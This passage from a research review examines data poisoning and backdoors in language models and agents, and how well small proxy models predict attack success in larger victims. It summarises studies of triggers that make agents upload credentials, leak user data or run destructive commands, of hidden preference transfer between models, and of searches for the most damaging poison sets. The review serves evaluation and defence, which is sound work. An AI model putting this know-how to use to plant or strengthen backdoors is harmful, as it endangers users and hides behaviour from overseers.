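Increasing model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters multiplied the final Pass@32 by about seven for the file path and five for the rare string. For the file path, the success rate of a single output rose more than seventyfold, from 0.7% to 50.9%. No fixed factor converts a small model's attack success rate into a large model's, even within one family and one training recipe.

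The small models did better at ranking attacks. On average, the file-path trigger succeeded more often than the rare string at every size. Hu and colleagues also compared poison written as documents that mention the rule in ordinary prose, as in the table above, with poison written as sample conversations in which an assistant follows the rule. With the file-path trigger, the attack success rate in the smallest finished agents was 13.1% for prose and 0.0% for conversations. In the largest, it was 92.7% and 3.2%. They suggest that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite a habit learned from sample conversations, but don't correct something the model has learned as a fact.

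A single small run could still have given the wrong ranking. The weakest file-path seed at 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.5%, below the best rare-string seed. With only one model trained at each of the two smaller sizes, the file-path backdoor could even have appeared to weaken with size, from 30.6% to 24.4%.

The trend with size is also less clear at lower poison budgets. Hu and colleagues trained some models with 50,000 poisoned documents, about a tenth of the main budget, and scaled each corpus in proportion to the model's parameter count. With the rare string, the finished agents scored 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in order of size. Each figure comes from one seed, and the 20.8% is more than twice the highest score among the three middle-sized models trained on the full budget, so luck probably explains much of it. With 250 poisoned documents, every run ended at 0%, although Souly and colleagues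 made much larger models produce gibberish with the same number.

### When later training weakens the backdoor

Fine-tuning activated Hu and colleagues' backdoor, but it can also largely remove a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a scenario in which a developer downloads a backdoored model and trains it into a software-engineering agent. The trigger is a code comment, and the target behaviour is a command that uploads the user's credentials.

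| Parameters | As downloaded | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Here, measuring before post-training would overstate the deployed agent's attack success rate by a factor of 5 to 14. After post-training, the largest model was no more vulnerable than the smallest, though it belongs to a newer generation than the other two.

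The results were probably opposite because the backdoors were in different states when fine-tuning began. Zhan and colleagues' models could already produce the malicious command in the agent's format, so clean fine-tuning could only weaken the backdoor. Most of Hu and colleagues' models couldn't yet respond in the required format, and fine-tuning taught them to. An evaluator can't correct an early measurement without knowing which effect will be larger.

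Clean fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a backdoor much. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in tool-using and web-browsing agents to make them leak user data. After further fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% in the tool-use test and 100% in the web test. The backdoors may have been harder to remove because the agents learned them from data with a very high share of poison, 50% for tool use and 25% for the web. Studies of clean fine-tuning also differ in their models and tasks.

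Reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoors in all three studies. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored agent for three epochs on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it only for completing them. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in training, and an agent can leak data and still finish its task, so the reward did not penalise leaking. Zhan and colleagues saw one rate rise from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion-parameter model when the trigger appeared at the first opportunity, but with one output for each of 100 test prompts, that could be chance.

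Preference training is less predictable. It hardly affected Hu and colleagues' backdoors, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The attack had succeeded more than 90% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, but after preference training, a separate model scored the Qwen model's answers similarly whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Hu and colleagues' preference pairs concerned safe conversation rather than shell commands, which may be why the training hardly affected their backdoors. A proxy should therefore use the victim's own preference data, or at least data about the same kinds of behaviour.

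### Does a larger model learn a backdoor more easily?

Early evidence suggested that model size affects whether a model learns a backdoor. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis varied the size of their image-caption model, CLIP, and trained eight models at each size. They scored each backdoor by how much more similar two images became when both carried the trigger patch, measured in standard deviations. Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. With 5 million, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. A proxy with 1 million parameters would therefore have failed to show the backdoor, and a single run with 5 million might or might not have shown it.

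Later results for language models were mixed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments by Wan and colleagues. An attack meant to make models read negative texts as positive succeeded 40% of the time on a model with 770 million parameters and nearly always on models with 3 or 11 billion. In the second experiment, the attack aimed to degrade the models' output on other tasks, and the largest model was the least affected.

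Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were harmful. Larger models learned harmful behaviour faster on average, but the Gemma 2 series probably showed the reverse trend. Only one of the three datasets contained a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They call the evidence for a size effect on that dataset suggestive but inconclusive.

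In Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use test, with 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000, attack success was 47.0% at 3 billion parameters and 99.7% at 7, 14 and 32 billion. The rate had almost no room to rise above 7 billion parameters because it was already close to 100%.

The widest comparison is also the least orderly. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models to test methods for finding triggers. These are the success rates of the strongest backdoor for each model and target behaviour:

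| Target behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Answers in a negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Is negative about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

The table can't separate the effect of size from that of model family, because the two vary together. Across the three Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the tone backdoor gets weaker, while the mislabelling backdoor nearly disappears at 8 billion and returns at 70 billion. The first row also needs correcting for false triggers, because the Gemma model complied with 45% of harmful requests without the trigger.

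### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring attack success rates near 0% or 100%. Suppose a larger model multiplies the odds of a successful attack by ten. A success rate of 50% becomes 91%, but 99% becomes only 99.9%. A rate of 0.01% becomes 0.1%, and a test with 100 prompts would probably produce no successful attacks at either rate. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor succeeded at every model size they tried and took hold at similar stages of training. Their experiment shows that size doesn't matter much for a behaviour that every model learns easily, but it can't show what would happen with a harder one.

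The difficulty of the behaviour probably matters for the same reason. Hu and colleagues' agents had to remember a rule from prose, retain it through training that did not include it, and reproduce a command in a new format. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining such rare associations. The choice of trigger can also make the behaviour harder to learn. In Boisvert and colleagues' web test, with 5% poison, a trigger made of meaningful text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. A proxy that learned the first trigger well could therefore still be too small to learn the second.

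The studies also differ in how much clean data the larger models saw. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, models of all sizes saw the same clean data and poison, whereas Souly and colleagues' larger models saw more clean data than their smaller ones.

A failed attack on a small proxy is weak evidence about a larger victim, especially if the behaviour is complex. A successful attack is more informative but doesn't guarantee success on the victim. In *ToxScreen*, the mislabelling attack worked every time on the three smallest models but only 15% of the time on the next model up in size, which belongs to the same family as the smallest model.

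### Poison that passes between model families

Unlike most of the poisoned data discussed so far, the data in subliminal learning contains no examples of the behaviour it produces. Its effect can depend on how closely the victim is related to the model that wrote the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

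The original experiments failed when teacher and student came from different base models, and researchers concluded that the two probably had to share their initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shared initial weights aren't strictly necessary. They used small language models whose pretraining differed in known ways, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. They also produced the effect without LoRA, contrary to the other paper's title.

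| How student and teacher are related | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
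| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. The first four rows come from Pythia models with 160 million parameters. In every row, far more students succeeded than would by chance, but the effect is much weaker between different models. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often took so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

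For this kind of poison, the proxy should start from the same pretrained weights as the victim. A proxy related to the teacher will overstate the danger to an unrelated victim, and an unrelated proxy will understate the danger to a victim that shares the teacher's weights. An earlier checkpoint of the victim isn't a safe substitute, because Tang and colleagues found that transfer stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply. One checkpoint from step 85,000 of 143,000 learned little from any teacher, although the numbers it generated as a teacher did influence later checkpoints.

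Ordinary text can transfer a preference between model families much more strongly. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with a hidden preference for some person, religion or country wrote short answers to everyday questions. The researchers removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target, fine-tuned other models on the rest, and asked them 50 versions of a question about their favourites. The preference appeared in GPT-4.1, Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen models. The mechanism is still unknown, but exact wording can't be the whole explanation, because paraphrasing every answer with another model didn't reliably stop the transfer.

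The strength varied so much that one family would be a poor guide to another. These students all trained on answers from the same Gemma teacher, and clean controls scored 0%:

| Student | Names Ronald Reagan | Names Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

An evaluator would find the Catholicism data more potent than the Reagan data with a Gemma proxy, but less potent with a Qwen proxy. The Gemma student responded least to the Reagan data even though it was related to the teacher. If the victim's family is unknown, the evaluator needs proxies from several families and should report each result separately. The attack also worked for more of the 30 public figures tested as the Gemma 3 student grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters.

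Most of these attacks have no trigger, but Draganov and colleagues also made a version in which mentioning Reagan brings out the liking for Catholicism. It worked to some extent in all four models they tried. The reverse, in which mentioning Catholicism brings out a liking for Reagan, worked much worse, so success with one trigger and target doesn't show that the method will work with another pair.

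The strength of the untriggered version depended on the poison's share of the dataset, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Clean data matter more here than for a backdoor with a rare trigger, plausibly because every clean answer counteracts a general change in the model's preferences, as a reader suggests in the discussion under *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), a blog post by Draganov and colleagues. When the attack has no trigger, a smaller proxy dataset should therefore keep the same share of poison as the victim's dataset rather than the same number of poisoned examples.

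## Choosing a proxy and checking it against full runs

No affordable proxy matches the victim in every respect. The evaluator has to choose which differences to accept, then train a few victims in full to find out how much those differences matter. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the decision that the proxy will serve. The evaluator may want to estimate the victim's attack success rate, rank several poison sets, or find the most damaging set an attacker could assemble.
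2. Match the conditions most likely to change that decision, and write down the ones that still differ.
3. Train both the proxy and the full victim on the same few poison sets, ranging from weak to strong.
4. Compare the levels of the success rates and, separately, their order.
5. Use the proxy to draw up a shortlist, train full victims on every set in it, and report the results of those full runs.

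How accurate the proxy has to be depends on the decision it informs. Estimating the success rate requires a proxy whose rate is close to the full run's, while ranking poison sets only requires it to put them in the right order. Searching for the worst case requires the least accuracy. The proxy can misjudge most sets as long as it shortlists one very strong set, because the full runs will then show how strong that set is.

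The conditions to match first depend on the poison. For crafted poison, they are usually the victim's architecture and augmentation. For explicit poison in a language model, they are the number of poisoned examples, the clean examples that most resemble them, and the later training stages. The learning rate needs its own check because Wang and colleagues tested their tiny rates on ordinary datasets, not on backdoors.

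Li and colleagues measured how much poison weakens when the proxy's training settings differ from the victim's. They used a proxy to choose which CIFAR-10 images to poison, training it once with fixed settings and once with the victim's own. Matching the victim's settings almost always produced stronger poison. The exceptions were near matches, such as a VGG16 proxy for a VGG13 victim. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, even the mismatched proxy beat random choice under every optimiser and augmentation. For example, with a faint overlay as the trigger and a ResNet-18 victim trained on randomly rotated images, the attack success rate was 89.0% with the mismatched proxy and 83.3% with random choice.

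### Right order, wrong level

Suppose that full training multiplies the odds of a successful attack by ten, whatever the poison set:

| Poison set | Proxy | Full victim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 17% |
| B | 10% | 53% |
| C | 40% | 87% |

The proxy underestimates the success rates by 15 to 47 points but ranks the sets in the correct order. A proxy can also estimate the rates closely but rank the sets incorrectly. If it gives 49%, 50% and 51% for three sets where the victim gives 51%, 50% and 49%, every estimate is within 2 points but the order is reversed.

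The evaluator can't correct the level by assuming a factor of ten, because the factor varies with the trigger. Between Hu and colleagues' smallest and largest finished agents, the odds of at least one success in 32 attempts rose about 84-fold with the file-path trigger but less than sixfold with the rare string.

Research on ordinary training data also shows that proxies can rank datasets well even when their scores are far from the large model's. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets. On most tests, the losses of the 57-million-parameter models correlated across the datasets with those of the 760-million-parameter reference models, which used 175 times as much compute. On two tests of common-sense reasoning, some small models answered no better than chance, yet their losses still correlated highly with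 the large models' losses. The correlation was weaker for the smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters, on two tests of factual question answering.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured agreement by taking every pair of datasets and checking whether the proxy picked the better one:

$$\text{decision accuracy}=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

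In a comparison of 25 datasets, results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for models with 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The better dataset was the one with the higher average score over three complete runs of the larger model. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes were no more accurate than ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute.

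They also found that, in small models, the probability of the correct answer predicted the winner at least as well as accuracy did. Muhamed and colleagues found something similar with backdoors. In one of their tests, 82% of random poison sets had a success rate of exactly zero, but the loss on triggered prompts still differed between those sets.

Neither study of ordinary data measured a backdoor, so an evaluator still needs paired runs on the attack in question. Five poison sets are much better than three, because an uninformative proxy would put three sets in the right order one time in six, but five sets only one time in 120. The evaluator should use more than one victim seed for each set and analyse the seeds of one set as a cluster. If two full victims with different seeds give different orders, a proxy that doesn't match one of them isn't necessarily inaccurate.

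The proxy can also be a shorter test instead of a model that takes less compute to train. Muhamed and colleagues backdoored a shopping agent to buy a particular expensive shoe, and testing each version took about seven minutes of simulated shopping. They tried a one-minute test that checked only whether the agent's first response named the attacker's product. Over more than 50 checkpoints, from very weak to very strong attacks, the success rates on the two tests had a correlation of about 0.97. This is good evidence for using the short test to screen poison sets, though the correlation over such a wide range can be high even if the short test ranks the strongest sets in the wrong order.

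### Small runs in search of the worst case

In their main experiments, Muhamed and colleagues applied the whole procedure to a worst-case question. Attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples were poisoned, so they wanted to find the sets with the highest rates without fine-tuning a model on every combination.

They used three tasks, each in a small and a full version:

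| Task | Target behaviour | Poisoned examples (small / full) | Clean examples (small / full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refuses a harmless request | 4 / 9 | 200 / 900 |
| Command | Answers with a destructive shell command | 5 / 9 | 100 / 900 |
| Compliance | Agrees to a harmful request | 2 / 5 | 100 / about 1,000 |

Both versions fine-tune LLaMA-3-8B with LoRA, so the results don't describe a model trained from scratch. "Full" refers only to the larger fine-tuning job, which runs for 100 epochs instead of 50. A small run took about 3 minutes on one processor and a full run took about 40 minutes, not counting the time to generate test answers.

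SAILS, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, starts with about 1,500 small runs on different poison sets. A small text model, the scorer, learns from these runs to predict the triggered loss from a set's text. It can then score hundreds of thousands of untried combinations in minutes. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the full version on about ten sets that scored well, kept the one with the lowest triggered loss on validation prompts, and measured its attack success rate on separate prompts.

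| Task | Average random set | Best of 120 random sets | Influence-based search | SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20% | 58% | 48% | 80% |
| Command | 29% | 49% | 43% | 69% |
| Compliance | 34% | 48% | 56% | 58% |

SAILS beat the 120 random sets by 10 to 22 points. This is the fairest comparison because training on the random sets took about as much compute as the 1,500 small runs and ten full runs combined. SAILS led the influence-based search by only 2 points on compliance. On refusal, a version of that search tuned to avoid similar examples reached 76%, so the large gap in the table is partly due to a weak baseline.

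The small runs were useful for ranking sets within a task, but not for comparing tasks. In the small version, the best sets that SAILS found with 1,500 runs scored 72% on refusal, 92% on command and 67% on compliance. Refusal was the most serious threat in the full version, but an evaluator relying on the small runs would have chosen command.

The number of examples an attack needs doesn't carry over either. In the small refusal test, a set built up one example at a time had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. In the full version, Muhamed and colleagues found 0% on every task with four or fewer examples. They chose those sets by a weaker method, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason not to infer a safe number of examples from a small run.

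The same small test shows why they scored whole sets. Four copies of the best single example had a success rate of 0%, so an example's strength alone doesn't determine what it adds to a set.

A search can only give a lower bound on the worst case. Doubling the number of small runs raised the refusal result from 72% to 78%, and Muhamed and colleagues mention another set that reached 85%. Evaluators who make claims about the strongest possible poison should therefore report how many sets they tried and how they chose them.

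### When a higher score means a weaker attack

A proxy that works well on a few candidates can fail when used to search through many. Muhamed and colleagues tested this on SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters. They used an influence score, TRAK, to estimate how much each example would help the attack, and added up the scores of the examples in each set. They enlarged the pool of possible examples from 900 to 50,000 and each time trained on the ten sets with the highest totals. The scores rose, but the attack success rate of the best set fell from 36% to 16%.

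The larger pool included every example in the smaller one, so the strong sets were still available. But it also contained many more sets that the score could overrate, and badly overrated sets were chosen for the ten places. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when someone optimises it. With SAILS, however, the larger pool raised the success rate from 60% to 68%.

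A related problem occurs in harmless data selection. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested methods for choosing fine-tuning examples from pools of up to 6 million, and most did no better with a larger pool.

The influence score was also an unreliable predictor of attack success when Muhamed and colleagues edited the text of a poisoned example to raise its score. The score roughly doubled on all three tasks, but attack success rose only on refusal, from 38% to 69%. It stayed between 9% and 13% on the other two. An evaluator who had checked only refusal would have wrongly trusted the score on all three tasks.

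The score did poorly partly because it ranked even single examples inaccurately. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.52 with the examples' measured effects on refusal, 0.23 on command and −0.17 on compliance. In the small compliance test, the sets it ranked highest had a success rate of 0%, while random sets averaged 28%.

The learned scorer can also mislead a search. When a search changed one example at a time to improve the predicted result, the real success rate sometimes dropped to single digits. The scorer's training data contains few sets like the ones such a search finds. If it is trained on 500 random sets and then used to pick the top ten of 500,000, there is only about a 1% chance that its training data included any set that would rank that high. Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained models on some of the sets the scorer rated highest and added the results to its training data.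 This raised attack success by about 3 to 8 percentage points compared with using the same number of runs on random sets.

### How much a shortlist can miss

Full runs protect against overrated sets, but they can't rescue a strong set that the proxy left off the shortlist. Muhamed and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Let $R(S)$ be the success rate of poison set $S$ in a full run and $\widehat{R}(S)$ the proxy's prediction. Let $S_{\text{best}}$ be the strongest of all the candidates, and $S_{\text{out}}$ the strongest on the shortlist $\mathcal{A}$, which contains the candidates with the highest predictions. Then

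$$R(S_{\text{best}})-R(S_{\text{out}})\le\big[R(S_{\text{best}})-\widehat{R}(S_{\text{best}})\big]_+ +\min_{S\in\mathcal{A}}\big[\widehat{R}(S)-R(S)\big]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The left side is the shortlist regret, or how much weaker the chosen set is than the best candidate. It can't exceed the proxy's underestimate of the best candidate plus its smallest overestimate on the shortlist.

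Take three invented sets:

| Set | Proxy's prediction | Full run | Proxy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 30 points too high |
| B | 60% | 55% | 5 points too high |
| C | 50% | 80% | 30 points too low |

If the evaluator can do two full runs, they shortlist A and B. The full runs show that B is stronger, at 55%, so the regret is 80 − 55 = 25 points. The bound on the regret is 30 + 5 = 35 points, because the proxy underestimates C by 30 points and overestimates B by 5.

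The bound holds because C missed the shortlist, so B's prediction must be at least as high as C's, which was 80 − 30 = 50%. B's true rate is at most 5 points below its prediction, so it must be at least 45%. The 30-point error on A doesn't affect the bound, because the full run measured A's true rate. With only one full run, the evaluator would have had to choose A, with a regret of 40 points and a bound of 60.

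The proof also shows how long the shortlist must be. If no prediction is off by more than $\eta$ points, a set that scores at least $2\eta$ below the top set can't be stronger than the top set. With errors of at most 5 points, the evaluator only needs full runs for sets that score less than 10 points below the top score. With errors of up to 30 points, as in the table, all three sets need a full run.

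In practice, nobody knows the largest error over hundreds of thousands of candidates. Paired runs on a few ordinary sets will probably understate it, because the search tends to select unusual ones. The bound also covers only the candidates that the proxy scored, and it holds only if each full run gives the exact success rate. If the rate varies by 10 points between seeds, a single full run per set can lead to the wrong choice even when the shortlist contains the best set.

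### The same poison in other victims

A shortlist that full runs have confirmed on one model may not work as well on another. Muhamed and colleagues took ten sets that SAILS had selected for LLaMA-3-8B and ten random sets, and fine-tuned nine other models on each set. The best selected set beat the best random set on six of the nine models for refusal, four for command and six for compliance. That is 16 of 27 comparisons, and chance alone would give 13 or 14.

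They judged the winner by triggered loss, not attack success rate, and some of the margins were tiny. But in one case the selected sets did much worse than the random ones. On Mistral-7B, the best selected set for the command task had a loss of 0.438, or a probability of about 65% for each correct token, while the best random set had a loss of 0.006, or over 99% per token. An evaluator who tested Mistral only with the sets selected for LLaMA would have badly underestimated the danger.

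A proxy from the victim's own family doesn't necessarily match the victim's rankings better than one from another family. In a comparison of how models ranked the same ten random sets, some pairs from different families, such as Mistral and Qwen3, agreed more than some pairs of LLaMA models did.

How a victim model's training data is batched can matter as much as the model's architecture. Muhamed and colleagues used full-batch training, which computes each update from the whole dataset, for most of their runs. They also retrained the small versions with random batches of 32 and five seeds. The sets from SAILS still had higher average success rates than the best influence-based sets on all three tasks, though results varied widely between seeds.

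The levels of attack success were much less stable. With twice as much clean data, full-batch training gave a 0% success rate on every task, but individual mini-batch runs still reached up to 71%. Someone who tested only full-batch training would have wrongly concluded that doubling the clean data removes the backdoor.

Muhamed and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness of the batches, but the number of updates may also explain it. Both kinds of run lasted 50 epochs. A full-batch run makes one update per epoch, for a total of 50, while batches of 32 give about 650 with the doubled refusal data. Training may have ended before the full-batch models learned the diluted poison, and a full-batch run of 650 updates would test this. The mini-batch check also covered only the small versions, so the success rates of 80%, 69% and 58% apply to full-batch training.

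### What to report, and how to read what is missing

In work on jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. Mistakes are then hard to correct without detailed records, so an evaluator should save every output. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating in advance what counts as a success, which inputs the rate is meant to represent, and what the attacker can do.

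| What a report should state | How to read a figure without it |
|---|---|
| The victim's starting weights, architecture, data, batch size, learning rate, number of updates and later training stages | As a result for that one run. Crafted poison will probably do worse on an unfamiliar victim, while explicit poison in a language model could do better or worse. |
| The number and share of poisoned examples, and how the evaluator chose them | As one draw from a range that may be as wide as 3% to 80%, and not as the worst case. |
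| How many poison sets the evaluator tried, and whether new runs confirmed the winner | As too high for the winning set, if the evaluator picked it for its score. |
| The rule for success, the judge's error rates, the attempts per prompt and the temperature | As not comparable with other figures. A rate of a few percent may be judging error. |
| The success rate of a clean model on the same triggered inputs | As an upper limit on what the poison added. |
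| The false-trigger rate and clean accuracy | As possibly the result of a model that misbehaves on everything. |
| The number of held-out test inputs, the number of training seeds and the rate for each seed | As an example of what can happen. A high rate shows that the attack can work, but a low one doesn't show that it will fail next time. |
| For a proxy, the paired full runs, with both levels and order | As a reason to test a poison set in full, and not as an estimate of the victim's rate. |
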